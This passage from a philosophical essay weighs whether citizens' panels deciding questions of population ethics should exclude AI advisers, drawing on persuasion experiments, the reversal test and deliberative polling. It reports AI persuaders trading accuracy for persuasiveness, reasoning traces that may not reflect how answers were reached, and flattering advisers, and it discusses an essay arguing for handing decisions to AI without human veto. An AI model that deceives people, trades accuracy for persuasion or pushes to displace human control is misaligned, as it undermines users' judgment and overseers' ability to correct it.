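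The theorem also requires that voters do better than chance. If each member had only a 40% chance of being right, the unassisted panel would be right 2% of the time, and an adviser to 50 of them would raise that to 70%. Nobody knows whether citizens do better than chance on population ethics, or whether its questions have right answers, so the theorem can't show that a panel would judge better without a shared adviser. It does show that, on any subject, 50 votes that depend on one source carry little more information than one vote. This matters for detecting steering even if there is no right answer, because whoever controls the source controls 50 votes.

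### Tailoring to the individual

Commentators often expect AI to persuade people by learning about them and choosing arguments to match. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this adds to persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers told each model which side to argue for and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or supplying facts. People in the control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

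The average version of the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

Tailoring to personal information contributed very little to this. The researchers gave some models the participant's opening rating and written explanation, and trained others on conversations that came with facts about the person, such as age, gender and party. These methods added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than 1. Conversation made a bigger difference, moving people 2.9 points further than a 200-word message with GPT-4o and 3.6 points further with GPT-4.5. A chatbot that answers the doubt someone has just typed is also tailoring its advice, without needing other information about them. But conversations also contain more text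 than a short message, so responsiveness may explain only part of the gap.

We can't learn much from a nine-minute chat about an adviser that has stored ten years of someone's conversations. Marchal and colleagues expect future systems to have this kind of memory, and they worry that such a system might filter out material it classes as too complex or distressing, and so keep its user from ever seeing an opposing view. Tailoring over years could become a serious problem, but that is a forecast, and the measured effect of tailoring within a conversation is small.

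### Goals that come from training

The philosopher who visits the panel also has goals, perhaps to win converts to totalism, but the members can ask about them. A chatbot's tendencies come from training its users didn't see, and its maker can change them for every user at once.

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues showed that a developer needs few resources to train a model to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much each reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it scored highest. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial model of the time. Across the open models that received this training, the share of accurate claims also fell by about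 2 percentage points, although the researchers had trained them only to persuade.

Ordinary updates can have similar effects. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o differed in the training OpenAI gave them after the main training run, using methods it has not made public. The newer version moved opinions 3.5 points further, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. A panel member who used GPT-4o throughout would have been unlikely to notice either change.

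*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) points out that even if both sides of a dispute use the same AI systems, the companies that build them can tilt the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Suppose that a totalist and a critical-level theorist prepare their talks to the panel with the same chatbot, and its maker has trained it to avoid any argument that a world with fewer people might be better. The totalist would get much more help, and the panel's members would see only that one speaker was more convincing.

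None of this is evidence that a company is steering people's moral views. In the experiments, the researchers told the models to persuade, and an adviser without that instruction may behave differently. It may also have a goal its maker never chose. Marchal and colleagues mention advisers that flatter users and confirm their biases, which would push different members in different directions.

### More claims than people can check

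The 2026 experiments suggest that AI's advantage as a persuader comes mainly from speed and volume. Participants held 18,978 text conversations with either an AI system or a human persuader, without knowing which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more.

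The researchers then limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294-word replies in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits its lead disappeared, though the debaters it now faced had also spent about eight more hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. A typical conversation in the first of these experiments lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims would be roughly one every 23 seconds.

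People couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones as they heard them. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether listeners felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* examines what this could mean if AI becomes far more persuasive than people without becoming reliably truthful. People often take being convinced by an argument as a sign that it is good. Suppose half the arguments a panel member meets are sound, and that sound ones convince her 80% of the time and unsound ones 20%. When an argument convinces her, there is an 80% chance that it is sound. If AI systems make unsound arguments just as convincing as sound ones, the chance falls to 50%, and being convinced is no longer evidence that an argument is sound. Philosophers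 call this undercutting defeat, because she loses her reason to believe the conclusion without learning anything against it. If she can't tell who wrote an argument, she also loses confidence in honest arguments written by people.

This would be especially bad for the question of happy lives, because we have no known answer to check against later. Present systems fall well short of the extreme case. In a follow-up survey 5 to 10 months after the 2026 conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect.

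### Opacity and a short record

What Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the track-record argument says that when a source reliably gets more answers right than you do, you should adopt its verdicts outright, because mixing in your own reasons would only lower your accuracy. Lange thinks this argument is dangerous when the source is an AI system. Human experts hesitate, contradict themselves and break the rules of their field, which helps other people notice when something has gone wrong. Lange argues that AI systems lack such signs, so their users are more likely to think them infallible.

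Chatbots now express doubt and write out their reasoning, which weakens Lange's point. But Marchal and colleagues note that the written reasoning may be a plausible story about an answer the model reached some other way. People also give false accounts of why they believe things, so opacity by itself doesn't separate the chatbot from the philosopher. The difference is that other philosophers had similar training and can often reconstruct how a colleague got from a premise to a conclusion.

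A long record of reliability could justify trusting an AI adviser that people don't understand, just as people can trust a barometer without knowing how it works. But AI advisers have existed for only a few years, and the change between the two versions of GPT-4o suggests that one version's record may not reliably predict how the next will perform.

Users may not use a record even when they have one. In an experiment by Landes and colleagues, 490 British adults tried a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to give useless advice to half of them. When one participant asked how to handle a group project whose other members weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. People rated this version far lower than the useful one. Yet when the chatbot then advised them on a moral dilemma, the two versions changed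 their answers by the same amount. So the organisers will probably have to act on a poor record themselves if it is to protect the panel.

Nobody has a proven record of reliability on moral questions. Lange says that users should not defer to an AI system on questions outside the field in which it has proved reliable. Population ethics is outside that field for every AI system, but the visiting philosopher has no proven record there either, so the AI adviser's short record doesn't set it apart on this question.

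### Equal influence in a single conversation

Some evidence seems to undermine the whole case. Landes and colleagues found that moral advice moved people equally whether it was labelled as coming from a human or an AI. Their 189 British participants considered six everyday dilemmas. In one, somebody agrees to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that it would fetch $300 online. Participants read four sentences of selfish or altruistic advice, attributed either to ChatGPT or to "Frederick Shields", a man with a doctorate in philosophy. On a 100-point scale, their answers were about 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after altruistic advice, under either label.

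*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, reaches the same result in four studies. Some used everyday dilemmas, and others used sacrificial ones, where saving some people means harming others. In one study, participants received AI and human advice together. When the advisers disagreed, participants went by the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed, with no general preference for either adviser. In another, participants decided first and then received advice. They were much less likely to keep their original answer if the advice went against it, and whether the adviser was human made no meaningful difference.

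These findings count against the idea that people are especially defenceless against machines. If panel members would follow Frederick Shields as readily as ChatGPT, an organiser who wants to protect them from undue deference has as much reason to exclude Shields as to exclude ChatGPT. Being convinced by a good argument is also not irrational just because a machine produced it. McKenna makes this point in *Sophistry on Steroids?* and adds that a chatbot's summary may well be a better guide to a subject than an ill-informed friend.

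However, the study of everyday dilemmas compared two labels, not human and AI writing, because GPT-4o wrote the advice attributed to Frederick Shields as well as its own. The study also limited all advice to four sentences. The later persuasion experiments found AI and human debaters equally persuasive under similar limits, but not when the AI had no limits on length or speed.

A chatbot could shift a society's opinions more than human advisers do, even if each conversation is equally persuasive. Suppose that one conversation in 20 changes the listener's mind. Ten thousand philosophers who each advise 100 people will change 50,000 minds, and so will one chatbot that advises a million. If half the philosophers favour plan A and half favour plan B, their effects will roughly cancel, but the chatbot may push all 50,000 people towards the same plan. No experiment on single conversations could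 detect this difference, because it depends on whether the conversations push people in the same direction.

### Pulpits and newspapers

Human institutions have had most of these features for centuries. Under Elizabeth I, the Church of England issued official sermons for clergy to read aloud in parishes across the country. Priests tailored their advice in the confessional. Lord Beaverbrook, who owned the *Daily Express*, told a Royal Commission in the 1940s that he ran the newspaper for propaganda. His readers couldn't see which stories his editors had dropped. If shared sources and hidden goals are reasons to keep chatbots away from the panel, they were also reasons to keep sermons and newspapers away from earlier panels.

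McKenna largely accepts this and concludes that the danger is an old one that AI makes worse. He worries about what he calls the marketplace of arguments, the supply of arguments that people draw on when they discuss public questions. Ideally it offers a fair sample of the good arguments on each side. People need time to think of arguments and publish them, which limits how much of the supply any one person can provide. AI removes that limit, and only a few companies can afford to build the leading systems. Even if those companies meant well, they could determine which arguments most people came across.

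McKenna's argument still holds now that AI has beaten champion debaters. He wrote when studies suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people, and he doubted that it would ever be much more so. But his worry was always about the quantity of arguments and who controls them.

His assumption that only a few companies will be able to supply them looks weaker. The small model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained was free to download, so a campaign group with a modest budget could do something similar. They add in the 2026 paper that cheap persuasion might help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. But many small groups that build on the same few free models might still pass on the same mistakes.

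Supporters of drawing the line at AI can reply that AI differs from pulpits and newspapers in degree, and that the degree matters. An official sermon reached the whole country, but people in the pews couldn't ask questions. A confessor could answer questions, but only for one parish. A chatbot can hold private conversations with a million people at once, and conversation is considerably more persuasive than a written message. The jury calculation shows how a difference of degree can be decisive: a newspaper whose verdict one voter in ten adopts does no harm to a large electorate, but one that four in ten follow can lead the majority to the wrong verdict.

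I think the reply works, but it doesn't justify drawing the line at AI, because the threshold of one sixth applies to whatever the voters are following, including a bishop. Many countries already limit how many newspapers or broadcasters one owner may control, for much the same reason.

### What an organiser could exclude

The best-supported reason for exclusion is that many people share one source. If the second panel exists to detect steering by an AI adviser, the organisers should keep out that adviser, other products from the same maker, and talks or briefing papers prepared with any of them. For the same reason, they should keep out a research institute that the maker funds and not let one philosopher brief the whole panel alone. This reason does not cover a program that only does the arithmetic for plans A and B, since it offers no opinion for the members to copy.

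Hidden goals justify excluding both a lobbyist who conceals a client and a chatbot whose maker won't disclose what it trained the system to promote. An honest lobbyist can name the client, but an honest developer may not know every tendency that training has produced. A disclosure rule will therefore exclude more AI systems than people, even if the organisers apply it evenly.

The AI's speed and volume justify a limit rather than a ban, because its lead over the debaters vanished when it wrote at their pace. An organiser could cap the length of replies and leave time between them to check claims. The cap should also apply to a human expert who hands out a 300-page dossier an hour before the vote. The present evidence on tailoring justifies very little beyond a rule against using members' personal data, and that rule would apply equally to a canvasser with a file on each voter.

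An adviser's opacity and lack of a record, whether it is an AI or a philosopher, are reasons to refuse its verdicts but still hear its arguments, since members can examine an argument without trusting whoever made it. If AI became so persuasive that members could no longer tell sound arguments from unsound ones, the organisers would have a reason to exclude AI arguments that they don't have for most human ones. Until then, even-handed organisers would let members use an AI calculator, and would not choose a columnist whom half the members already read daily as the panel's only expert.

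## Whether a human-only baseline merely favours the present

Under the human-only rule, the 101 citizens may use books, newspapers and a visiting philosopher but no AI. That is roughly the help an educated person had in 2020, before chatbots became common. Critics of the rule see nothing special about that date. Organisers in 1500 could have allowed manuscripts but banned printed books, organisers in 1995 could have allowed libraries but banned web search, and both could have called their panels unassisted. The critics argue that the aids of 2020 seem natural only because people are used to them.

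### The king who distrusted writing

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC, Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth offers writing to King Thamus as a cure for poor memory. The king replies that writing will weaken memory, because people who rely on marks outside themselves will stop exercising their own memories. He adds that they will read so much without a teacher that they will seem wise without being wise. Socrates says that a reader who questions a written text finds only the same words again, and the author isn't there to defend them.

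In Plato's *Phaedrus*, King Thamus objects that writing weakens memory. An organiser who agreed with him would confiscate the citizens' notes along with their phones, but the human-only rule lets them keep the notes. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, count literacy as a cognitive enhancement, like the genetic changes that are their main subject. Socrates also complains that texts cannot answer a reader's questions or respond to criticism. A chatbot can do both, so someone who shared this objection would admit the chatbot before the book.

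The king was partly right, since few modern readers can recite a long epic from memory, as trained performers in oral cultures could. Most people would still say that writing was worth this loss. But the fact that books turned out well is weak evidence about AI advisers, because their reach and speed are so different.

### More help or less

The critics allege status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey in which economists offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Some customers already had much more reliable service than others. Of these, 60.2% chose to keep what they had, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of the customers with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it, and 5.8% chose the more reliable service.

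Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is a way to detect status quo bias. When someone thinks that increasing some quantity would make things worse, the test is to ask whether decreasing it would also make things worse. If they say yes, they believe that the present amount is a local optimum, meaning that small changes in either direction do harm. Few points on a curve are local optima, so they need to explain why the present amount is one. If they can't, there is reason to suspect the bias. Bostrom and Ord's example is human intelligence, which many people don't want to raise and almost nobody wants to lower.

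Let *Q*(*h*) be the quality of the judgment of the citizens' panel with an amount of help *h*, and let *h*₀ be the amount that the human-only rule allows.

1. A defender of the rule claims that members would judge worse with an AI adviser, so *Q* falls as help rises above *h*₀.
2. Would they judge better without the books and the philosopher? Few people would say so, since many members would not know what the options were. So *Q* also falls as help drops below *h*₀.
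3. The defender is therefore committed to the view that *Q* peaks at *h*₀, and has to explain why.
4. The explanation can't be that people have managed well with *h*₀, because people in 1995 could have said the same about a smaller amount. If the peak is at the help available in 2020, anyone who put it at the help available in 1995 was wrong.

The defender might reply that an AI adviser is a huge addition. Bostrom and Ord accept that their test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain a peak. Suppose the members score 60 for understanding the arguments under the human-only rule, 66 with an AI calculator and an accurate AI summary of the briefing papers, and 55 when everyone relies on one AI adviser. The defender would be right to object to the adviser but wrong to ban all AI, because the members score highest with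 the calculator and summary.

A better reply is that "amount of help" combines several quantities, including the share of members who follow a single source. Someone who objects that an adviser would raise this share can apply the reversal test and ask whether a lower share than today's would be worse. They can consistently answer that it would be better, and that fewer members should rely on the same newspaper columnist. Bostrom and Ord describe a similar case. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because it gives parents too much control over what their children are like. He also seems to think parents already have too much control, so his view may pass the test.

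This reply answers the charge of bias, but it does not justify the aids used in 2020. Someone who gives it wants a panel that depends less on shared sources than panels did in 2020, and would also exclude some human sources.

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord's reversal test needs modifying, that they should clarify what burden of proof it imposes, and that they overlook one way to meet that burden. Clarke also thinks the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they do. They disagree, too, about a thought experiment in which a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of modern humans, debates whether to raise its intelligence to our level. Bostrom and Ord say that the tribe could not have foreseen literature or humour, and conclude that uncertainty about the effects of enhancement is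 a strong reason in its favour. Clarke grants that the cleverer tribe would probably live longer but sees no good reason to think it would be happier, since people in some pre-industrial groups seem at least as happy as people in industrial societies.

Clarke's objection applies to AI advice too. Books brought benefits that nobody in Plato's Athens could have predicted, but we can't infer from this that the unpredictable effects of AI will be good on balance. The objection removes a presumption in favour of new practices but doesn't justify one in favour of old ones. Bostrom and Ord note that opponents of enhancement could accuse its supporters of a bias towards novelty. Hofmann (2020) contrasts a bias of that kind with status quo bias in *Progress bias versus status quo bias*.

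### The flooded library

People who want to keep things as they are often cite the costs or risks of change. Bostrom and Ord devised the double reversal test to address such arguments. In their example, a chemical that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Doctors offer a permanent gene therapy that raises intelligence just enough to make up for it, and it seems obvious that people should accept. Years later, the chemical is about to disappear, which would leave everyone cleverer than before the contamination. If it would be absurd to poison the water again to keep intelligence where it is, Bostrom and Ord argue, then there is a strong case for offering the therapy even if there had never been a chemical.

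Suppose a flood ruins the citizens' panel's library and closes the road the philosopher takes to reach the panel. The members' score for understanding the arguments falls from 60 to 45, then returns to 60 after the organisers bring in an AI adviser. Six months later, the library and the road reopen. If the organisers should still keep the adviser, the test implies that there was a strong case before the flood for combining the adviser with the books and the philosopher, an arrangement the human-only rule forbids.

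A defender of the rule has a better answer here than an opponent of the gene therapy, because the adviser was standing in for the philosopher and the two may largely duplicate each other. Nobody would put poison back in the water, but a town that brings in drinking water by lorry after a flood sensibly stops when the taps work again. If the score with all three aids is 62, the adviser adds only 2 points, which may not be worth the risk that half the panel will copy its verdicts. If the score is 75, the organisers would need a much stronger reason to remove it. The double reversal test doesn't show that the defender is biased, but it does show that the defender needs to know the score with all three aids.

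Bostrom and Ord accept that reversing a change is sometimes reasonable. If people had taken growth hormone to offset a fall in average height, they might sensibly stop once the cause of the fall disappeared, because they would otherwise outgrow clothes and buildings designed for people of the present height. This is a transition cost, as is the expense of moving the United States to the metric system, which few people doubt is better.

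Transition costs are a good reason for organisers to introduce an AI adviser slowly, since they have to check it, train moderators and write rules for its use. But most of these costs arise once, while any benefits recur at every meeting, so they are a poor reason never to introduce one. A thought experiment in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) shows how to tell whether such costs are someone's real reason. A genie offers to switch Britain to driving on the right, with every road sign reversed and every driver waking up with vivid memories of driving on that side. Many people would say that Parliament then has no reason to prefer the left. If the genie offered the organisers a fully tested adviser that every member already knew how to use, anyone who still refused it would need a reason other than transition costs.

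### Bakers' hours

A person can favour existing arrangements without noticing that people made them. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that limited bakers' working hours. Over the next three decades, it also struck down minimum wages and other protections for workers. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained the mistake in a 1987 article, "Lochner's Legacy". *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (Bernstein 2003) summarises his argument that the justices saw markets under the common law, the rules judges had developed case by case, as part of nature. They therefore saw a law that helped bakers as interference, and thought the state had played no part in the existing distribution of wealth, even though the state's own rules of property and contract had helped to produce it.

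Copyright law, school curricula, broadcasting rules and public funding for universities also helped determine which books the citizens have read and which philosophers count as experts. If organisers report that an AI adviser distorted 19 votes, they imply that the 45 votes cast without it were undistorted. They could just as well report that the human-only panel missed arguments that would have changed 19 minds. In *The Partial Constitution*, Sunstein (1993) criticises American constitutional law more broadly for treating the status quo as neutral and every departure from it as partisan.

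Bernstein argues that "Lochner's Legacy" gets its main historical claims wrong, including that the justices thought the common law was part of nature. Sunstein (2003), in *Reply*, concedes that the article was not a work of legal history but maintains that the Court used common-law baselines to question legislation. The panel's organisers don't need to settle this dispute, because they could make the mistake even if the justices never did.

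According to Sunstein, the justices also used their baseline to overturn laws. Researchers who only make a comparison overturn nothing, and they can use the aids of 2020 as a reference point without thinking them the best, just as surveyors measure heights from sea level without thinking it the best height. If organisers let the 45 votes overrule the 64 because AI had "interfered", they would be much closer to the error that Sunstein attributes to the Court.

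Denying that the present is best does not rule out a bias towards it. Bostrom and Ord discuss the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US government and had many doubts about using medicine to extend life. The council said it did not consider the present average lifespan ideal, but also that it would not favour a shorter one. Bostrom and Ord reply that the council still needed to argue that both a longer and a shorter lifespan would be worse. The same applies to organisers who say that human-only panels aren't ideal but want every panel to stay human-only, though not to organisers who run both human-only and assisted panels and publish both results.

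### Where the habits came from

The case for human-only panels usually assumes that people without AI deliberate reasonably well. Wei Dai, who has long written about how humanity might go wrong in working out its values, questioned this in a 2021 exchange with the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had proposed separating deliberation from competition because he feared that competition pushes people to adopt whichever ideas spread best, rather than the ones they would endorse on reflection. If AI systems competed on people's behalf, people could take years to work out what they want. He trusted the familiar kind of moral change, in which people think and talk, gradually adjust their norms and raise new generations.

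Dai replied that this kind of deliberation may work only because of competition. Present habits of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because societies adopted them to avoid being conquered or to raise living standards. Beliefs also serve as signals, as clothes do, so without competition they may drift like fashions. Technology can also damage these habits unintentionally, and Dai thought cable news and social media already had.

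Christiano agreed that competition is an important check and that removing it is scary, but he saw little evidence that societies would backslide permanently. He guessed that people would lose about 10% of the future's potential value through failures of deliberation that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% through failures that are harder to avoid. Dai guessed well over half. Neither figure rests on a calculation, and Dai's evidence of decline consisted of local policy debates and acquaintances who had become certain that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. Some people have reasoned badly in every period, so these examples don't show that reasoning is worse than it was in 1990.

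Dai's historical account is better supported, and it gives another reason not to regard a panel without AI as human judgment in its natural state. If Dai is also right about social media, organisers who wanted undamaged human deliberation would have to exclude social media too, though its past effects on the members would remain.

A defender of the present could reply that competition has tested these habits, so perhaps they are close to the best available. Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, similarly suggests that inclinations such as status quo bias probably have some lasting adaptive value. Bostrom and Ord accept such an argument for the size of the human heart relative to the body, but only because the heart has the same job it had in prehistory and people still want it to do that job. Competition between societies rewarded habits that won wars and raised incomes, not correct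 answers about whether to create billions of happy lives, so the habits that survived may be no good at finding those answers.

### No privilege for people

Bentham's Bulldog's 2026 essay on handing decisions to AI goes furthest in denying human judgment a special standing. It quotes the philosopher Evan Williams, who doubts that anyone could name an earlier society that avoided oppressive discrimination, unnecessary wars and routine torture. Our own society has presumably gone wrong too. Bentham's Bulldog expects advice from AI to correct only some of these errors, because people would accept the advice they least mind following and keep the errors they most want to keep. On this view, giving humans a veto would be like letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

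The essay sets six conditions for a handover. People need strong evidence that the AI systems are not scheming. The systems must be good at philosophy, willing to hold moral views that most people reject, and open to changing their values when they meet new evidence. Their preferences must be coherent, which the essay says is not true of current models. They must be far more intelligent than people before they take over most decisions. They must first do well in lower-stakes work, such as running a company. Before the full handover, there must also be a period in which people make most high-stakes decisions in consultation with AI.

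The chess comparison assumes what the panel most needs to find out. Everyone can see that a beginner who vetoes Carlsen's moves loses, but ethics has no final score to show whether a totalist or a critical-level theorist was right. Bentham's Bulldog admits that ethics is hard to verify and proposes that people first satisfy themselves that a system is good at philosophy, then ask it what the moral truths are, if there are any. But the people who certify the system belong to the same error-prone society, and if they learned their standards from the system, their verdict means little, as with the test by professional philosophers.

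Someone might accept that AI would judge better and still want people to decide because the future is theirs. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already hand power to representatives, that children can't vote, and that most of the beings these decisions affect may be digital minds. The essay also offers a compromise in which people control the solar system and AI systems decide what happens in the rest of the universe. Voters can remove representatives at the next election, so that comparison supports handing power to AI only if people can take it back.

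### Keeping *David*

Some philosophers think favouring what exists can be justified. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate this with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose he had made it from a unique material that he could have reused for a statue of Eve that everyone agreed would be more beautiful. On Cohen's view, destroying *David* would be wrong, because people should value the particular statue as well as how beautiful it is. A large enough gain can outweigh this reason, though we should still regret the loss.

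Nebel uses Cohen's principle to answer the reversal test. If both increasing and decreasing something would destroy an existing valuable thing, such as a way of life, then a person has a reason to resist both changes, and that reason depends on what exists now. He calls this only a partial rescue, because the reasons for change may still be stronger. The principle is also unsettled. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021) distinguishes three versions and raises problems for two.

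Juries, reading groups and public meetings are plausibly worth keeping in Cohen's sense. A town might reasonably keep its public meeting even if an AI-assisted one scored a few points higher. But Pugh and colleagues point out that much of the reason to keep *David* comes from its history. If Michelangelo had just finished *Eve* and wanted to reuse its material for something better, we would mind much less. People have argued face to face for as long as they have had language, while web search dates from the 1990s. So conservatism about value supports keeping the practice of arguing in person, but not the particular set of aids people had in 2020.

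Pugh and colleagues also imagine a case with enough spare material to make *Eve* without touching *David*, so there is no conflict. Similarly, an AI-assisted panel does no harm to a separate human-only panel. Conservatism counts against AI advisers only where they crowd out the older practice, for instance if people stop attending public meetings. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has a related worry that radical enhancement could change people's outlook so much that it cuts them off from what they now value. Davies (2017), in *Enhancement and the conservative bias*, doubts that cognitive or anti-ageing enhancement would change people's values as severely as Agar predicts. How far AI advice would change them is also an empirical question.

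Even where the argument works, it justifies keeping human-only deliberation but doesn't show that we should follow its conclusions. A family can likewise have good reason to keep a grandfather's clock that no longer tells the right time.

### What people can still undo

Another argument for keeping some human-only panels appeals to option value, the benefit of being able to change course after learning more. It does not rely on the present being good. Bostrom and Ord point out that uncertainty alone doesn't favour the status quo, because a change may turn out better than expected as well as worse. This is correct when the choice can't be reversed, but it leaves out the benefit of being able to go back.

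Suppose that relying on AI advisers everywhere has a 60% chance of turning out well, with a value of 10, and a 40% chance of turning out badly, with a value of −10. A society that commits itself for good can expect

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

Another society also adopts the advisers but keeps enough human-only panels to notice a bad result and return to where it started, which has a value of 0. If the panels cost 1, it can expect

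0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 5.

In general, the panels are worth their cost if it is less than the chance of a bad result multiplied by the loss they would prevent. Here that product is 0.4 × 10, or 4. If the chance of a bad result were 5%, the product would be only 0.5, and the society should stop paying for the panels.

People in any period could have made the same argument, as critics complain, and for a while they would have been right. When writing was new, a Greek city would have had good reason to keep some people who could remember its laws and poems without writing. That reason faded as the city gained experience with writing, and the reason to keep human-only panels should also fade if AI advisers build up a good record.

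The argument requires that the panels would notice the problem and that people would act on what they found. It also requires that one choice be harder to reverse than the other, which is true here. Organisers can give a human-only panel an AI adviser next week, but once everyone has grown up with AI advisers, it would take a generation to produce citizens who had not. A search engine is as easy to add later as an adviser, so it is worth protecting a supply of people whose judgment AI has not formed, but not the set of tools that existed in 2020.

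Bentham's Bulldog asks why it should be less risky for humans to hold power that may pass to AI than for AI to hold power that may pass back to humans. If the handover comes early, the essay recommends a legal process, like a constitutional convention, through which people could retake control. Such a process needs people who can still judge without AI, so anyone who wants the handover to be reversible has a reason to keep some human-only deliberation going.

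The argument can still fail if waiting does too much harm. Bentham's Bulldog expects rapid technological change to force decisions faster than people can make them, while Christiano guesses that each year's delay in settling space would lose about a billionth of its value. Both could be right, because they are talking about different decisions. The citizens could spend ten years deciding whether to fill distant galaxies with happy lives and lose almost nothing, but they might have only days to decide how to stop a new virus.

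## A baseline defined by good process

Organisers who see no special merit in the tools of 2020 could adopt the good-process baseline instead. They would then have to say under what conditions people judge well. The 101 citizens would presumably need time, accurate information, arguments from several sides and a fair chance to speak.

### Calm judges and fair discussions

The philosopher John Rawls used a simple version of this idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defined considered judgments as the moral judgments people make when nothing is likely to distort them. He excluded judgments that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from a particular answer. A panel member who owns shares in a company that hopes to build digital minds fails this standard on the question of happy lives, even if she votes alone without a phone. A calm member with no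 stake in the answer can meet it while reading a chatbot's summary.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described good conditions for a conversation instead of for an individual. In his ideal discussion, everyone able to contribute may take part, and all have an equal chance to make and question claims. The speakers are sincere, and nobody changes position except in response to a better argument. No actual meeting fully meets these conditions, but people can compare meetings by how close they come.

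Other philosophers hold that something is good for people because they would want it if they knew more. Sobel (2009) discusses these theories in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. His examples include a woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that the marriage would be unhappy, and someone who would love pineapple but has no desire for it because they have never tasted it. Influential versions imagine a person fully informed about every option and what it would be like to live with it.

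One person can meet Rawls's conditions with some quiet time, and a well-run group can come close to meeting Habermas's. Nobody can have full information, so organisers who prefer the third idea need a practical substitute.

### A weekend in Dallas

Deliberative polls are the best-developed substitute. The political scientist James Fishkin devised them in 1988, and organisers have held more than 150 in over 50 countries and jurisdictions (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *What is Deliberative Polling®?*). In one, called America in One Room, 526 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas in September 2019 discussing 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*).

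| Stage | What happens | Help that participants receive |
|---|---|---|
| First questionnaire | A random sample of voters rates each proposal from 0 to 10 | None from the organisers |
| Briefing | Experts with opposing views and an advisory committee check papers that give the best arguments for and against each proposal | Selected information, in print and on video |
| Small groups | About 13 people, whom the organisers group at random, discuss each subject with a moderator | One another's arguments and experiences |
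| Questions to experts | Each group agrees on questions, and a panel of experts who disagree answers them | Specialist knowledge |
| Final questionnaire | Participants privately rate the same proposals again | Only what they remember |

Participants had a 90-minute small-group session and a 90-minute session with experts on each of the five subjects, which came to about 15 hours of organised help. A strictly unaided baseline would exclude all of it. The Stanford lab calls the first questionnaire the "baseline poll", but someone who defines the baseline by good process would use the last one instead.

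Fishkin and colleagues explain that they don't simply send people the briefing papers because, in polls that tested the parts of the process separately, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. Participants also have to weigh the arguments in discussion with people who disagree. The organisers don't ask them to reach a consensus, and they keep the questionnaires confidential so that nobody feels pressure to go along with the group. Moderators are trained to intervene as little and as neutrally as possible, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's synopsis of the method.

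Before the weekend, Democrats and Republicans were sharply opposed on 26 of the proposals. Stanford News (2021) reports that by the end they had moved closer on 22 of them, and that 19 of these changes were statistically significant. A control group of 844 people answered the questionnaires without the briefing or the discussions.

The Stanford lab holds that such changes represent the conclusions the public would reach if people were better informed and more engaged. Nobody can test this claim directly, because it is about millions of people who were not in Dallas. The new opinions may also not last. Involve's *Deliberative Polling*, a guide from a British organisation that promotes public participation, notes that some changes tend to reverse in follow-up studies. If people later change their minds again, a poll can still show what they think under good conditions, but it is less clear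 that they have reached a settled view.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) makes the comparison that the Cosmos Institute post describes. It judges AI systems against these polls, on the principle that a system should influence people's views roughly as a deliberative poll on the same subject would.

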